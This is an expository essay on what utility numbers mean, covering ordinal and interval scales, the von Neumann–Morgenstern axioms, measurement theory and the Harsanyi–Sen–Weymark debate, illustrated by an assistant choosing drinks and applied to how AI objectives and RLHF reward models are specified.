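# Comparing welfare within and between persons: what utility numbers mean, and what this implies for specifying the goals of AI systems

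## Preferences, welfare and utility numbers

Utility theory represents a person's preferences by numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes the person ranks higher. Economists use these numbers to model what people buy, and decision theorists use them to work out how a rational person would choose when results are uncertain. Engineers who build AI systems use similar numbers as objectives, which are the quantities that a system's training or planning is designed to increase. The numbers look like measurements, and readers can easily infer more from them than they represent. Readers may conclude that a holiday numbered 10 is twice as good as one numbered 5, or that a person with a 10 has more at stake than a person with a 5. Whether either conclusion follows depends on how the numbers were derived.

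For example, an automated assistant at a bar might have to choose a drink for a customer called Ann. It can order a beer, a soft drink or nothing, but stock runs low in the evening, so an order may not always arrive. The assistant needs an objective, which is a rule for ranking outcomes as better or worse. The objective could be "whatever Ann prefers" or "whatever is best for Ann". A programmer who tries to write down either one will probably end up with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, and may not notice that Ann's preferences, her welfare and these numbers are three different things.

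### What Ann wants and what is good for her

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as judging it more desirable or more worth choosing. Preference therefore always involves a comparison, so ranking beer above a soft drink is a preference but merely craving beer is not. A person is indifferent between two drinks if she finds each at least as good as the other, which differs from having no view about how they compare.

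Some economists identify preference with choice, or with the disposition to choose, a position known as revealed preference theory. On that view, if Ann picks the beer then she prefers the beer, and there is no further fact to discover. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2023) defends a version of this view, in which preferences are rankings that take in everything the person thinks relevant, and calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". The dispute affects what the assistant can learn from Ann's order history. If preferences are judgements, her past choices are only evidence of what she prefers, and sometimes poor evidence, since she may have chosen the soft drink last week because she misread the menu.

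Welfare is how well a person's life or situation goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some goods, such as knowledge or friendship, benefit people for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

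Suppose Ann prefers beer to a soft drink, not knowing that her medicine makes alcohol dangerous. The soft drink is better for her on nearly any theory of welfare, and an assistant that serves her preferences will harm her. Preferences and welfare can also differ when she knows the relevant facts. If Ann is not taking the medicine but orders a soft drink to keep a friend who has given up drinking company, she may knowingly be choosing what is worse for herself, and for a good reason. Hausman's broad notion of preference allows for this because her ranking reflects everything she cares about, including how other people fare.

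Desire theories link welfare most closely to wanting, but even their defenders have had to weaken the link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard cases. An adolescent whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his head and, in his rage, wants to pull the trigger. Satisfying his strongest present desire would not make his life go well, which pushes the theorist to count desires over a whole life. Derek Parfit then imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, with severe suffering if the person goes without. If welfare is the total of satisfied desires, the person should start taking it. The theorist might respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life. But an orphan raised in a monastery may have no idea what work as a cook or a gardener would be like, and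 so want to stay a monk, when he might be better off outside. The theorist can answer that only informed desires count, but then the desires that make up welfare differ from those an ordering history would show.

Economists still had a practical reason to work with preferences. Pleasure and pain are private and hard to measure, and even harder to compare across people, whereas choices can be observed. According to the encyclopedia, welfare economists therefore came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices and represent with utility functions. Hausman has proposed a weaker link, that satisfied preferences are evidence of well-being, whatever well-being consists in. *Can an evidential account justify relying on …* examines this proposal as a possible basis for public policy. Hausman's proposal fits Ann's case better than equating well-being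 with preference satisfaction does. Her preference for beer gives the assistant some reason to think that beer would be good for her, but the medicine defeats that reason.

From here on, Ann takes no medicine and knows what she is choosing between. Even so, numbers built from her preferences represent only those preferences, and reading them as amounts of welfare requires a further assumption.

### Numbers that carry only an order

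Suppose Ann prefers beer to a soft drink and a soft drink to nothing. An ordinal utility function records only that ranking. It could assign 0 to nothing, 1 to the soft drink and 2 to the beer, or it could assign −7, 3 and 1,000. Any change to the numbers that keeps their order gives an equally good ordinal utility function for her.

For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, given any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if Ann finds the beer at least as good as the soft drink, and the soft drink at least as good as nothing, then she finds the beer at least as good as nothing. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it could be led through a series of trades that loses them money, which decision theorists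 call a money pump. Suppose Ann preferred beer to a soft drink, a soft drink to cider, and cider to beer. Starting with a cider, she would pay a few pence to swap it for the soft drink, a few more to swap that for the beer, and a few more to get the cider back. She would then have the drink she started with and less money, and the same trades could be repeated.

Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other ordinalists argued that utility numbers can only rank outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their challenge with a choice between tea and coffee. If you choose tea over coffee, we can conclude that tea has the greater utility for you, but it is hard to see which choice could show that its utility is twice as great, or what it would mean for an outcome to have a utility of 5.

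Ann's ranking of the drinks is enough for the assistant as long as whatever it orders is sure to arrive. Suppose instead that the soft drink is certainly in stock, but there is an even chance that the beer has run out, in which case the bar closes and Ann gets nothing. It seems natural to average the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If nothing, the soft drink and the beer have utilities 0, 1 and 2, trying for the beer averages 1, the same as the soft drink. If the beer's utility is 10 instead, trying for it averages 5 against 1, so the assistant tries for the beer. With utilities of 0, 9 and 10, it averages 5 against 9, so the assistant orders the soft drink. All three assignments represent Ann's ranking perfectly but lead to different conclusions about what to order, so the programmer needs to know something about Ann that her ranking of the drinks does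 not contain.

### How a gamble fixes a number

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to get the missing information by asking people about gambles. Suppose Ann can choose between a soft drink for certain and a lottery that gives her a beer with some probability and otherwise nothing. She takes the lottery if the chance of beer is 0.9 and the soft drink if it is 0.2. At a chance of 0.6, she does not mind which she gets.

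That one answer determines where the soft drink falls between the other two outcomes. The programmer can freely choose the numbers for getting nothing and for beer, say 0 and 10. The lottery's expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability, is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Since Ann is indifferent between the lottery and the soft drink, the soft drink must also get 6. If the programmer had chosen 20 for getting nothing and 30 for beer, the soft drink would get 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26.

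The method presupposes that Ann ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and a sceptic may ask why she should. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered by deriving this from conditions on her preferences alone. There are four of them, and they apply to lotteries as well as to drinks:

1. Completeness: Ann can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
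3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
4. Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does when both come mixed with the same chance of the same third thing. If she ranks beer above the soft drink, a coin toss for a beer or nothing must be at least as good to her as a coin toss for a soft drink or nothing.

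The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy these four axioms if and only if we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the probability-weighted averages rank the lotteries as the person does. Such an assignment is called an expected-utility function. Ann doesn't have to calculate these averages when she chooses. The numbers summarise preferences she already has, so beer's utility of 10 doesn't explain why she prefers it.

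The theorem also shows which other utility functions represent Ann's preferences. If u is an expected-utility function for her, so is every v = au + b with a positive, and no other function is. Changing u to v multiplies every lottery's average utility by a and adds b, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. Conversely, given any other expected-utility function for Ann, we can choose a and b so that au + b matches it at nothing and at beer. Her answer about the gamble then implies that the two functions also match at the soft drink. Mathematicians call such a change a positive affine transformation, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the looser name "positive linear transformation".

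| Numbers for Ann | Nothing | Soft drink | Beer | Chance of beer that matches a certain soft drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| u + 20 | 20 | 26 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 3u − 18 | −18 | 0 | 12 | 0.6 |
| u squared | 0 | 36 | 100 | 0.36 |

Squaring keeps the order of the drinks, so the last row is a valid ordinal utility function, but it is wrong as an expected-utility function. An assistant that used it would try for the beer with a 0.5 chance of getting it, when Ann would rather have the soft drink than take that chance.

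Real people may not fully satisfy the axioms. Completeness is doubtful for options that differ greatly in kind. Critics of continuity point out that many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. But the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, and crossing carries a small chance of death, so the objection is weaker than it sounds.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a counterexample to independence that is harder to dismiss. In the encyclopedia's version there are 100 tickets. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 tickets that pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest, and many now choose the larger prize. The second choice is the same as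 the first, except that the $2,400 prize has been removed from the same 66 tickets in both options. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Decision theorists disagree about whether such people are irrational or the axiom is too strict. Either way, if a customer chooses like this, a programmer cannot find a list of numbers that reproduces all her choices by averaging. Ann is assumed to satisfy all four axioms.

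### Where an AI system's objective comes from

Developers usually set an AI system's objective in one of two ways. They can write the reward by hand, as when the assistant's programmer types in 0, 6 and 10, or when a game-playing program gets a point for each win. If nobody knows how to score a task by formula, such as answering a question helpfully, developers can learn the reward from people's comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, the people whose judgements serve as training data, mark the better of two outputs for the same request. The developers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs, so that the chosen outputs tend to score higher. They commonly assume that the chance of a choice depends on the difference between the two scores (the Bradley–Terry model). They then train the system by trial and error to produce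 outputs that the reward model scores highly.

By either route the system ends up pursuing numbers, and somebody has to know what the numbers mean. Ann's preferences among nothing, a soft drink and a beer can be represented by utilities of 0, 6 and 10, or equally well by 20, 26 and 30. A soft drink has 60 per cent of the utility of a beer on the first scale and about 87 per cent on the second, so that percentage depends on the choice of scale. The step from nothing to a soft drink is one and a half times the step from a soft drink to a beer on both scales. This ratio looks more promising, but it may describe only how she chooses between gambles, and not how much better the drinks are for her.

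Suppose Ben joins Ann, and the assistant has to order one drink for them to share. Ben has his own expected-utility function, based on his own answers about gambles, with a zero and a unit that somebody chose separately from Ann's. The program can subtract Ann's numbers from Ben's, but each of the four axioms concerns only one person's preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that utility functions do not permit meaningful comparisons between people without further assumptions.

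## What "twice as good" would have to mean

Suppose the programmer wants the assistant to save Ann money, and adds a rule that it should order the beer, which costs more, only if the beer is at least twice as good for her as the soft drink. The program divides the beer's utility of 10 by the soft drink's 6, gets 1.67 and orders the soft drink. A colleague has stored Ann's utilities with 5 subtracted from each, which gives −5 for getting nothing, 1 for the soft drink and 5 for the beer. His copy of the program divides 5 by 1 and orders the beer. Both sets of numbers represent Ann's preferences correctly, so the problem must be the rule.

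### Statements that survive a change of scale

Psychologists once argued over a similar problem. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its members still disagreed in their final report of 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought they disagreed mainly about what "measurement" means. He proposed sorting scales by how much their numbers can change without losing information. Apart from numbers that only label things, like those on footballers' shirts, he distinguished three types of scale.

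| Type of scale | Changes that keep its information | Everyday example | Example from Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Her ranking of the drinks |
| Interval | v = au + b, with a positive | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit; calendar dates | Her utilities from gambles |
| Ratio | v = au, with a positive | Length; weight | The most she would pay for each drink |

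People choose both the zero and the unit of an interval scale, but only the unit of a ratio scale. Length has a ratio scale because a rod of no length measures 0 in both inches and centimetres. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, so Stevens held that it is meaningless to call one temperature reading on them twice another, although one period of time can be twice as long as another.

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) states the idea as a test. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if every permitted change of scale leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. For example, if yesterday's maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, the ratio of today's to yesterday's is 1.10. In Celsius the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. If the maximum rises from 60 to 79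 to 99 degrees Fahrenheit over three days, the first rise is 0.95 times the second. In Celsius the rises are 10.6 and 11.1 degrees, and the ratio is still 0.95.

"Cardinal utility" is an older name for utility numbers whose differences carry information, and Suppes and Zinnes list it among the interval scales. Ann's numbers work the same way as the temperatures.

| Numbers for Ann | Nothing | Soft drink | Beer | Beer ÷ soft drink | (Beer − soft drink) ÷ (soft drink − nothing) |
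|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 6 | 10 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| u + 20 | 20 | 26 | 30 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| u − 5 | −5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| u − 2 | −2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0.67 |

A programmer who wants beer to be exactly twice as good can subtract 2 from every utility. Subtracting (6r − 10)/(r − 1) instead gives any ratio r except 1. The last column stays the same because the arbitrary choices of a and b in v = au + b cancel. Subtracting one value of v from another removes b, and dividing one difference by another removes a.

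Suppes and Zinnes point out that whether arithmetic on an interval scale is meaningful depends on the whole statement, not on the operation alone. We can meaningfully say that January's average maximum temperature was higher than February's, but not that two days' maximums add up to more than a third day's. We can compare averages because adding a constant to every reading adds the same constant to both averages. Expected utilities are averages too, so comparing them is meaningful for the same reason.

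Adding up utilities is less safe. If the assistant scores an evening by the total utility of the drinks it orders, three soft drinks get 18 and one beer gets 10. With the colleague's numbers, three soft drinks get 3 and one beer gets 5, which reverses the ranking. The constant no longer cancels because it is counted three times for the soft drinks and only once for the beer. An assistant that can choose how many drinks to order may then behave differently because of a zero that somebody picked for convenience.

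*Terminology suggestion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, blames part of the confusion on the word "utils", which some writers use as a unit of utility. The word makes utility sound like a quantity that people can add and double. The post recommends "degrees utility" instead, because people who are used to thermometers already know not to double a temperature. One commenter objected that "degrees Fahrenheit" names a particular scale, so any two readings are comparable, while 34 and 54 "degrees utility" might be on different people's scales. Another had heard people call something at 80 °C twice as hot as something at 40 °C, so people may be less wary of doubling temperatures than the post assumes.

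A third commenter doubted that utils measure anything, and suggested using a measurable quantity instead, such as money or years of healthy life. Someone who says that beer is twice as good may well have such a quantity in mind. At least four such quantities would give the sentence a definite meaning.

### Gains, prices, quantities and pleasures

The speaker may mean that beer gives twice as large a gain over some baseline. If the baseline is having no drink, Ann gains 10 from beer and 6 from the soft drink, a ratio of 1.67. This ratio is the same as before, but now it passes the test. On the scale that runs 20, 26, 30, the gains are still 10 and 6, because having no drink is itself an outcome, so its number shifts with the others.

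The ratio depends on which outcome we count from. Suppose the bar also serves water, which has a utility of 4 for Ann, so that she is indifferent between water for certain and a 0.4 chance of beer with nothing otherwise. Counted from water, beer gains her 6 and the soft drink 2, so beer is three times as good. Counted from nothing, it is 1.67 times as good. Both ratios describe her gambles accurately. She would exchange a certain soft drink for a 0.6 chance of beer if the alternative was nothing, and for a one-in-three chance if the alternative was water, and dividing 1 by those chances gives 1.67 and 3. Her preferences don't determine which baseline the programmer should use. If the bar hands out free water, counting from water makes sense, since that is what she will have if the assistant orders nothing. Whichever baseline the programmer picks, they are also assuming that differences in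 expected utility measure how much better one drink is than another, and we may not be able to learn that from her choices between gambles.

Money has a zero and a unit that everyone understands. Ann would pay at most $5 for the beer and $3.50 for the soft drink, a ratio of 1.43, and the ratio stays the same if we convert the sums into cents or euros. But it measures how good the drinks are for her only if every dollar matters equally to her, and by her own utilities it doesn't. If the values of drinks and money simply add, giving up $3.50 lowers her utility by 6, and giving up $5 lowers it by 10. She loses about 1.7 per dollar over the first $3.50 and about 2.7 per dollar over the last $1.50, so each dollar matters more to her as she has fewer left.

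The ratio also depends on Ann's wealth. If she had only $4 on her, she could offer no more than $4 for the beer, and the ratio would fall to 1.14 even though she liked beer as much as before. The baseline matters too, because her prices are for having a drink instead of nothing. If she would pay $2 for water, then with free water on the table she would pay roughly $3 for the beer and $1.50 for the soft drink. By this measure, the beer would be twice as good as the soft drink, instead of 1.43 times as good.

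"Twice as good" could also mean "as good as two". Ann would swap one beer for four soft drinks but not for two, so on this reading a beer is more than twice as good as a soft drink, perhaps as much as four times. Shopkeepers and children trading sweets often use this measure. It assumes that the second soft drink adds as much as the first, which is rarely true of drinks. If each soft drink added 6, two would be worth 12 to Ann, and she would give up a beer worth 10 for them. She refuses, so the second must add less than 4.

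The answer can also depend on whether we divide the beer or multiply the soft drink. Suppose Ann finds half a beer as good as one soft drink, but needs more than two soft drinks to match a whole beer. Then dividing the beer gives a ratio of 2, while adding soft drinks gives a ratio above 2. With lengths, the two methods must agree. If half of a long rod is as long as a short rod, then two short rods laid end to end are as long as the long one.

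A hedonist would instead ask how much pleasure the drinks give. Pleasure seems to have a natural zero, the point at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and if it does, we can ask whether beer is twice as far above that point. Stevens describes an attempt to measure loudness in this way. The sone scale, which the British committee had taken as its test case, is based on experiments in which listeners judged the ratio between the loudness of two tones. One committee member objected that any law relating sensations to physical stimuli was meaningless until someone explained what adding sensations would mean. Stevens replied that a scale doesn't need addition if people can judge ratios directly, and he classed the sone scale as a ratio scale, within the limits of error.

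In principle, then, Ann could report that the beer was twice as pleasant as the soft drink. Her reports would have to be consistent, so if she also says the soft drink is three times as pleasant as water, she should say beer is six times as pleasant as water. Loudness judgements may pass such checks even if pleasure judgements do not. But even perfect reports would not justify dividing 10 by 6. Suppose beer was twice as pleasant as the soft drink and Ann chose between gambles purely by their average pleasure. The neutral experience would then have a utility of 2, as in the last row of the table above, and having nothing to drink would be unpleasant, half as far below neutral as the soft drink is above it. In reality Ann cares about things other than pleasure, such as keeping a friend company, so her utilities need not follow her pleasures. And unless hedonism is true, twice the pleasure is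 not the same as twice the benefit.

The four readings give different results because they measure different things: which chances Ann would accept, what she would pay, how many soft drinks would replace a beer, and how the drinks feel. A programmer should start from the decision the assistant has to make. The rule about saving Ann money needs no ratio. She would pay $1.50 more for the beer than for the soft drink, so if each costs less than the most she would pay for it, the assistant should order the beer whenever it costs less than $1.50 extra.

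### Whether welfare has a zero of its own

Some philosophers think "twice as good" can describe welfare itself, not only gains, prices or quantities of drink. According to *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023), philosophers often assume a ratio scale of welfare, for example in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. To justify this assumption, they have to explain what determines the zero point.

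An obvious candidate for the zero point is a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. John Broome claims to get a ratio scale from an interval scale by specifying a level of welfare to call zero, and Nebel cites Matthew Adler for a similar view. Nebel replies that this gives a scale of distances from the specified level, not of welfare. Zero on the Celsius scale, for example, is physically important because it is the freezing point of water. A day at 20 °C is twice as far above freezing as a day at 10 °C, but it is not twice as hot. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from the lowest possible temperature, the two days are at about 293 and 283, so the warmer day is only about 1.04 times as hot.

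Broome's side could answer that "twice as far above neutral" is all they need. That seems right for many purposes, and the claim is meaningful as long as something other than the numbers fixes the neutral level. It is in effect the baseline reading with a well-chosen baseline. But a neutral level for lives doesn't help much in comparing drinks. Suppose Ann's life without a drink this evening is a million of her units above neutral. With a soft drink it is 1,000,006 above, and with a beer 1,000,010, so her life with the beer is only 1.000004 times as good as her life with the soft drink. Someone who calls beer twice as good must be comparing what the drinks add to her life, which again requires us to specify what she would have had instead.

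A more ambitious way to get a ratio scale is to measure welfare as we measure length. One rod is twice as long as another if it matches two copies of the shorter rod laid end to end. Measurement theorists call this extensive measurement, and *Extensive measurement in social choice* (Nebel 2024) describes it as the standard approach to constructing a ratio scale. To apply it to welfare, we need a way to combine lives.

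In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel uses "value" to mean how good a life is for someone. Like a height, a value in this sense is not itself a number. He suggests one way to combine values, which is to imagine that a person could lead several lives, one after another. The combination of values a and b, written a∘b, is the value of a single life that would be just as good for her as a life with value a followed by a life with value b. A life is twice as good as another if it is just as good as living the other twice. If three lives of one kind are just as good as two of another, the second kind is 1.5 times as good as the first. When no whole numbers of lives match exactly, longer and longer sequences give closer and closer approximations of the ratio.

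Combining values now also fixes the zero, which is the one value that makes no difference when added to any other. Nebel calls this value null. Living a life with null value after your own would leave you neither better nor worse off. A life of torture has a negative value, because living it after your own would be worse than living your own life alone. Nebel lists eight conditions on the ranking and the combining. If they hold, a theorem that Otto Hölder published in 1901 guarantees that we can give each value a number u so that u(a∘b) = u(a) + u(b). We can multiply all these numbers by a positive constant, but we can no longer shift them, because adding 5 to each would raise the left side of the equation by 5 and the right side by 10.

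Using addition to represent combining lives is only a convention. Suppose we assign 3 to one life and 6 to another that is exactly as good as living the first twice. We could instead assign them 2³ = 8 and 2⁶ = 64, and represent combining by multiplication, since 8 × 8 = 64. The second life is still twice as good as the first, because it is still exactly as good as living the first twice, even though 64 divided by 8 is 8. On Nebel's account, the ratio is a fact about the lives, and we can calculate it by dividing their numbers only if we represent combining by addition.

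The main difficulty is to find a way of combining things that can play the role of addition. Combining drinks does not work, because one of the conditions says that if *a* is better than *b*, then *a* combined with *c* must be better than *b* combined with *c*. Ann prefers a soft drink to nothing, but after four she may well prefer nothing to a fifth. Combining whole lives in sequence looks more promising, since she would start the second life thirsty again. But 3 + 6 equals 6 + 3, so the order of the lives cannot matter, and anyone who thinks it better to go from a miserable life to a happy one than the other way round will reject this. In *The Sum of Well-Being* (2023), Nebel examines several proposals, including combining stretches of time within a life and combining whole lives led in sequence or side by side, and finds that all of them carry "highly controversial commitments about the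 good".

Measuring length also involves choosing how to combine things. We lay rods end to end, but we could put them at right angles and measure the diagonal, in units that philosophers have called "dinches". A rod that matched two equal rods combined in this way would be twice as long as each of them in dinches, but only about 1.41 times as long in inches. *Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement* argues that this would be a bad way to measure length, because it would require a new science that might not explain the phenomena as well as ours does. So physics gives us a reason to lay rods end to end. Nobody has a comparably successful theory of welfare that favours one way of combining lives over the others.

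Nebel says he is exploring what such a scale would require, not arguing that welfare has one. His account makes it hard to dismiss "twice as good" as nonsense, but it gives the assistant's programmer nothing to put in the code, because nobody has led two lives in a row and compared them with a third.

We may also be able to compare improvements in welfare without being able to combine levels of welfare. If we can say when one improvement is at least as large as another, and if these comparisons satisfy suitable conditions, we can lay improvements end to end as we do rods. Going from nothing to a soft drink and then from a soft drink to a beer adds up to going from nothing to a beer. Nebel shows that this gives ratios between improvements but not between levels, which is also all an interval scale provides. The type of scale depends on the method of measurement, as it does for the hardness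 of minerals. The Mohs scale, which is based on which minerals scratch which, only ranks them, but other tests allow ratio scales of hardness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Measured by Ann's gambles, the step from nothing to a soft drink is one and a half times the step from a soft drink to a beer. Another method, such as asking her directly how large each improvement is, might give a different figure.

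## Whether gambles measure how much better an outcome is

On the utility scale, Ann's step from nothing to a soft drink is one and a half times as large as her step from a soft drink to a beer, because she would swap a guaranteed soft drink for a 0.6 chance of a beer. But her willingness to swap may depend on how she feels about risk as well as on how much good the drinks do her.

### Cal's caution

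Cal enjoys each drink exactly as much as Ann does, and having nothing bothers him exactly as much. But he dislikes risk, so he will give up a guaranteed soft drink for a gamble between beer and nothing only if the chance of beer is at least 0.8. On a scale where having nothing is 0 and beer is 10, his soft drink gets 8, so the step from nothing to a soft drink is four times the step from a soft drink to beer.

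Suppose that welfare is pleasure, so that each drink benefits Ann and Cal equally. Then the ratio between the two steps in welfare is the same for both of them, so the gambles give the wrong ratio for at least one. We can't tell which. Suppose, for example, that having no drink gives a welfare of 0 and beer gives a welfare of 10. The lottery that Ann finds as good as a soft drink then has an average welfare of 6, and Cal's has an average of 8.

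| Welfare from a soft drink | Ann, who swaps it for an average of 6 | Cal, who swaps it for an average of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cautious | Very cautious |
| 6 | Neutral | Cautious |
| 7 | Likes risk | Slightly cautious |
| 8 | Likes risk | Neutral |

Every row fits their choices. Dietrich makes the same point about money in *Welfare vs. Utility* (2026). If a person's utility rises more slowly as she gets richer, each extra dollar may be doing her less good than the last, or each may be doing her the same good and she dislikes risk to her welfare. Each dollar could even do her more good than the last, if she dislikes that risk strongly enough.

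Some apparent caution is probably an effort to avoid regret. If Cal tries for a beer and gets nothing, he may regret it all evening, while Ann hardly minds. Getting nothing after a failed gamble would then be a worse outcome for him than simply having nothing, and the programmer should list those outcomes separately instead of treating Cal's outcomes as the same as Ann's. But it still seems possible for Cal to want better odds than Ann even if he feels no more regret than she does.

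### The Sen–Weymark objection

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued from the expected-utility axioms that the good of a society is a sum of its members' utilities, and claimed this as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that those utilities might not measure welfare, and John Weymark later developed the objection formally. Applied to Ann alone, it goes as follows:

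1. Improvements in welfare have sizes, so there is a fact about how much good the soft drink does Ann compared with the extra good of a beer.
2. The four axioms are only about her ranking of options, including lotteries. None of them mentions how much better one option is than another.
3. If a set of scores ranks her options correctly, so does any other set that puts them in the same order.
4. The axioms therefore give us no reason to treat one of these sets, rather than another, as the measure of her welfare.

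The third step is consistent with the earlier finding that an assistant which squares Ann's utilities orders the wrong drink, because that assistant squared the utilities before averaging them. Averaging first and then squaring the result keeps every lottery in the same place in her ranking. For example, a guaranteed soft drink and a 0.6 chance of a beer both average 6, so both score 36. But the step from nothing to a soft drink is now 36 and the step from a soft drink to a beer is 64, so the second step is larger.

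Expected-utility numbers are special because we can find a lottery's score by averaging the scores of its prizes. Hilary Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017) describes the objection as a challenge to say why a measure of welfare must have that property. Fleurbaey and Mongin's *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015) separates two complaints. Sen objects that welfare may have its own scale, which need not match the one that gambles provide. Weymark objects that using expected-utility numbers at all is a matter of convenience. Someone could accept Weymark's complaint while doubting that improvements in welfare have definite sizes.

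A defender might answer that the theory contains more than a ranking because it also describes how to mix lotteries, for instance by tossing a coin between them. But we choose the arithmetic that represents mixing, just as we choose the arithmetic that represents combining lives. On the squared scale, an even mix of prizes scoring *a* and *b* scores ((√*a* + √*b*)/2)², which preserves the ranking. A 2004 version of Weymark's paper on measurement theory extends the objection to accounts of expected utility that include mixing. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that John Broome and Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of the theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he denies that it gives a compelling reason to treat utility differences as meaningful.

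### Bernoulli's hypothesis and other replies

Harsanyi did not accept that expected utilities and welfare differ. In a reply that Greaves quotes, he imagines a planner who lets people's expected utilities represent their interests when choosing policies, but refuses to call those utilities welfare. He calls this a "camouflage operation". According to Dietrich, he also regarded dislike of risk as a by-product of diminishing benefits. On that view, Cal insists on a 0.8 chance because a beer adds little to what a soft drink already gives him. This may well be true of many customers, but we described Cal as an exception, and Harsanyi can only reply that no such person could exist. The charge of camouflage also doesn't answer Sen, who was asking why expected utilities should represent people's interests in the first place.

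Broome calls the missing premise Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that people should maximise expected benefit instead of expected wealth. According to the hypothesis, one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. Broome doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of *how much* better one thing is than another. In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, Broome (1992) defends the hypothesis by bringing together the contexts in which we weigh goods, including across people and across times. Roughly, if the same numbers work both for weighing a benefit against a chance and for weighing tonight's benefit against tomorrow's, we have more reason to treat them as amounts of good than if they worked only for chances.

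Bernoulli's hypothesis is about what is better for a person, which may differ from what the person prefers. Suppose the soft drink gives Cal a welfare of 6, and he prefers it to a 0.7 chance of beer. Trying for the beer has an expected welfare of 7, so the hypothesis implies that it is better for him. A programmer who infers Cal's welfare from his choices between gambles must therefore assume both that Bernoulli's hypothesis is true and that Cal chooses gambles according to his own good. Dietrich objects to the hypothesis itself because it requires neutrality towards risks to welfare. If Cal wants to make sure of having something, it is hard to see why he must be wrong about his own good.

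Fleurbaey and Mongin try to close the gap with a proof. They imagine an observer who ranks certain outcomes by adding up people's welfare. The observer's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected-utility axioms and agrees with everyone whenever they all have the same preference. The observer's utility for an outcome is then some increasing function *f* of total welfare. By Harsanyi's theorem, it is also the sum of people's own expected utilities, suitably scaled, each of which is an increasing function of that person's welfare. For two people with welfare *w*₁ and *w*₂,

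*f*(*w*₁ + *w*₂) = *f*₁(*w*₁) + *f*₂(*w*₂).

If one unit of welfare moves from the first person to the second, the total stays the same, so the second person's utility must rise by as much as the first person's falls, whatever levels they started from. If welfare varies continuously and the two levels can vary separately, this happens only when all three functions are straight lines with the same slope. Differences in expected utility would then be proportional to differences in welfare.

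The example of Ann and Cal shows how much this proof assumes. If they chose among a continuous range of drinks as they choose among these three, their utilities could not both be straight-line functions of the same welfare. Then an observer who satisfied the axioms could not both add up their welfare and always agree with the preferences between gambles that they share. A utilitarian who thinks Cal too cautious for his own good could refuse to defer to those preferences, and the proof would not apply.

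Greaves thinks that Sen and Weymark's question has no definite answer, so no proof could settle it. She compares it with asking whether one cubic package is twice as big as another. We can tell which package is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, she suggests, before decision theory people could say which lives were better, but the meaning of "well-being" didn't settle what makes one improvement twice as large as another. Harsanyi could then make the word more precise, without changing the subject, by deciding to measure improvements by gambles, much as physicists decided that "mass" would mean rest mass.

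Her argument depends partly on how hard it is to name a rival scale. She knows of three proposals. The first counts the distinct levels of happiness between two states, which assumes hedonism and a finite number of levels. The second uses whatever physical quantity happiness turns out to depend on, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. The third divides a life into components, such as health and housing, whose contributions add up, but she doubts that these components contribute independently. She also argues that a count of levels may have little to do with how much a change matters, whereas a scale based on how good lotteries are must have some connection with it. Her conclusion about the meaning of "well-being" is tentative.

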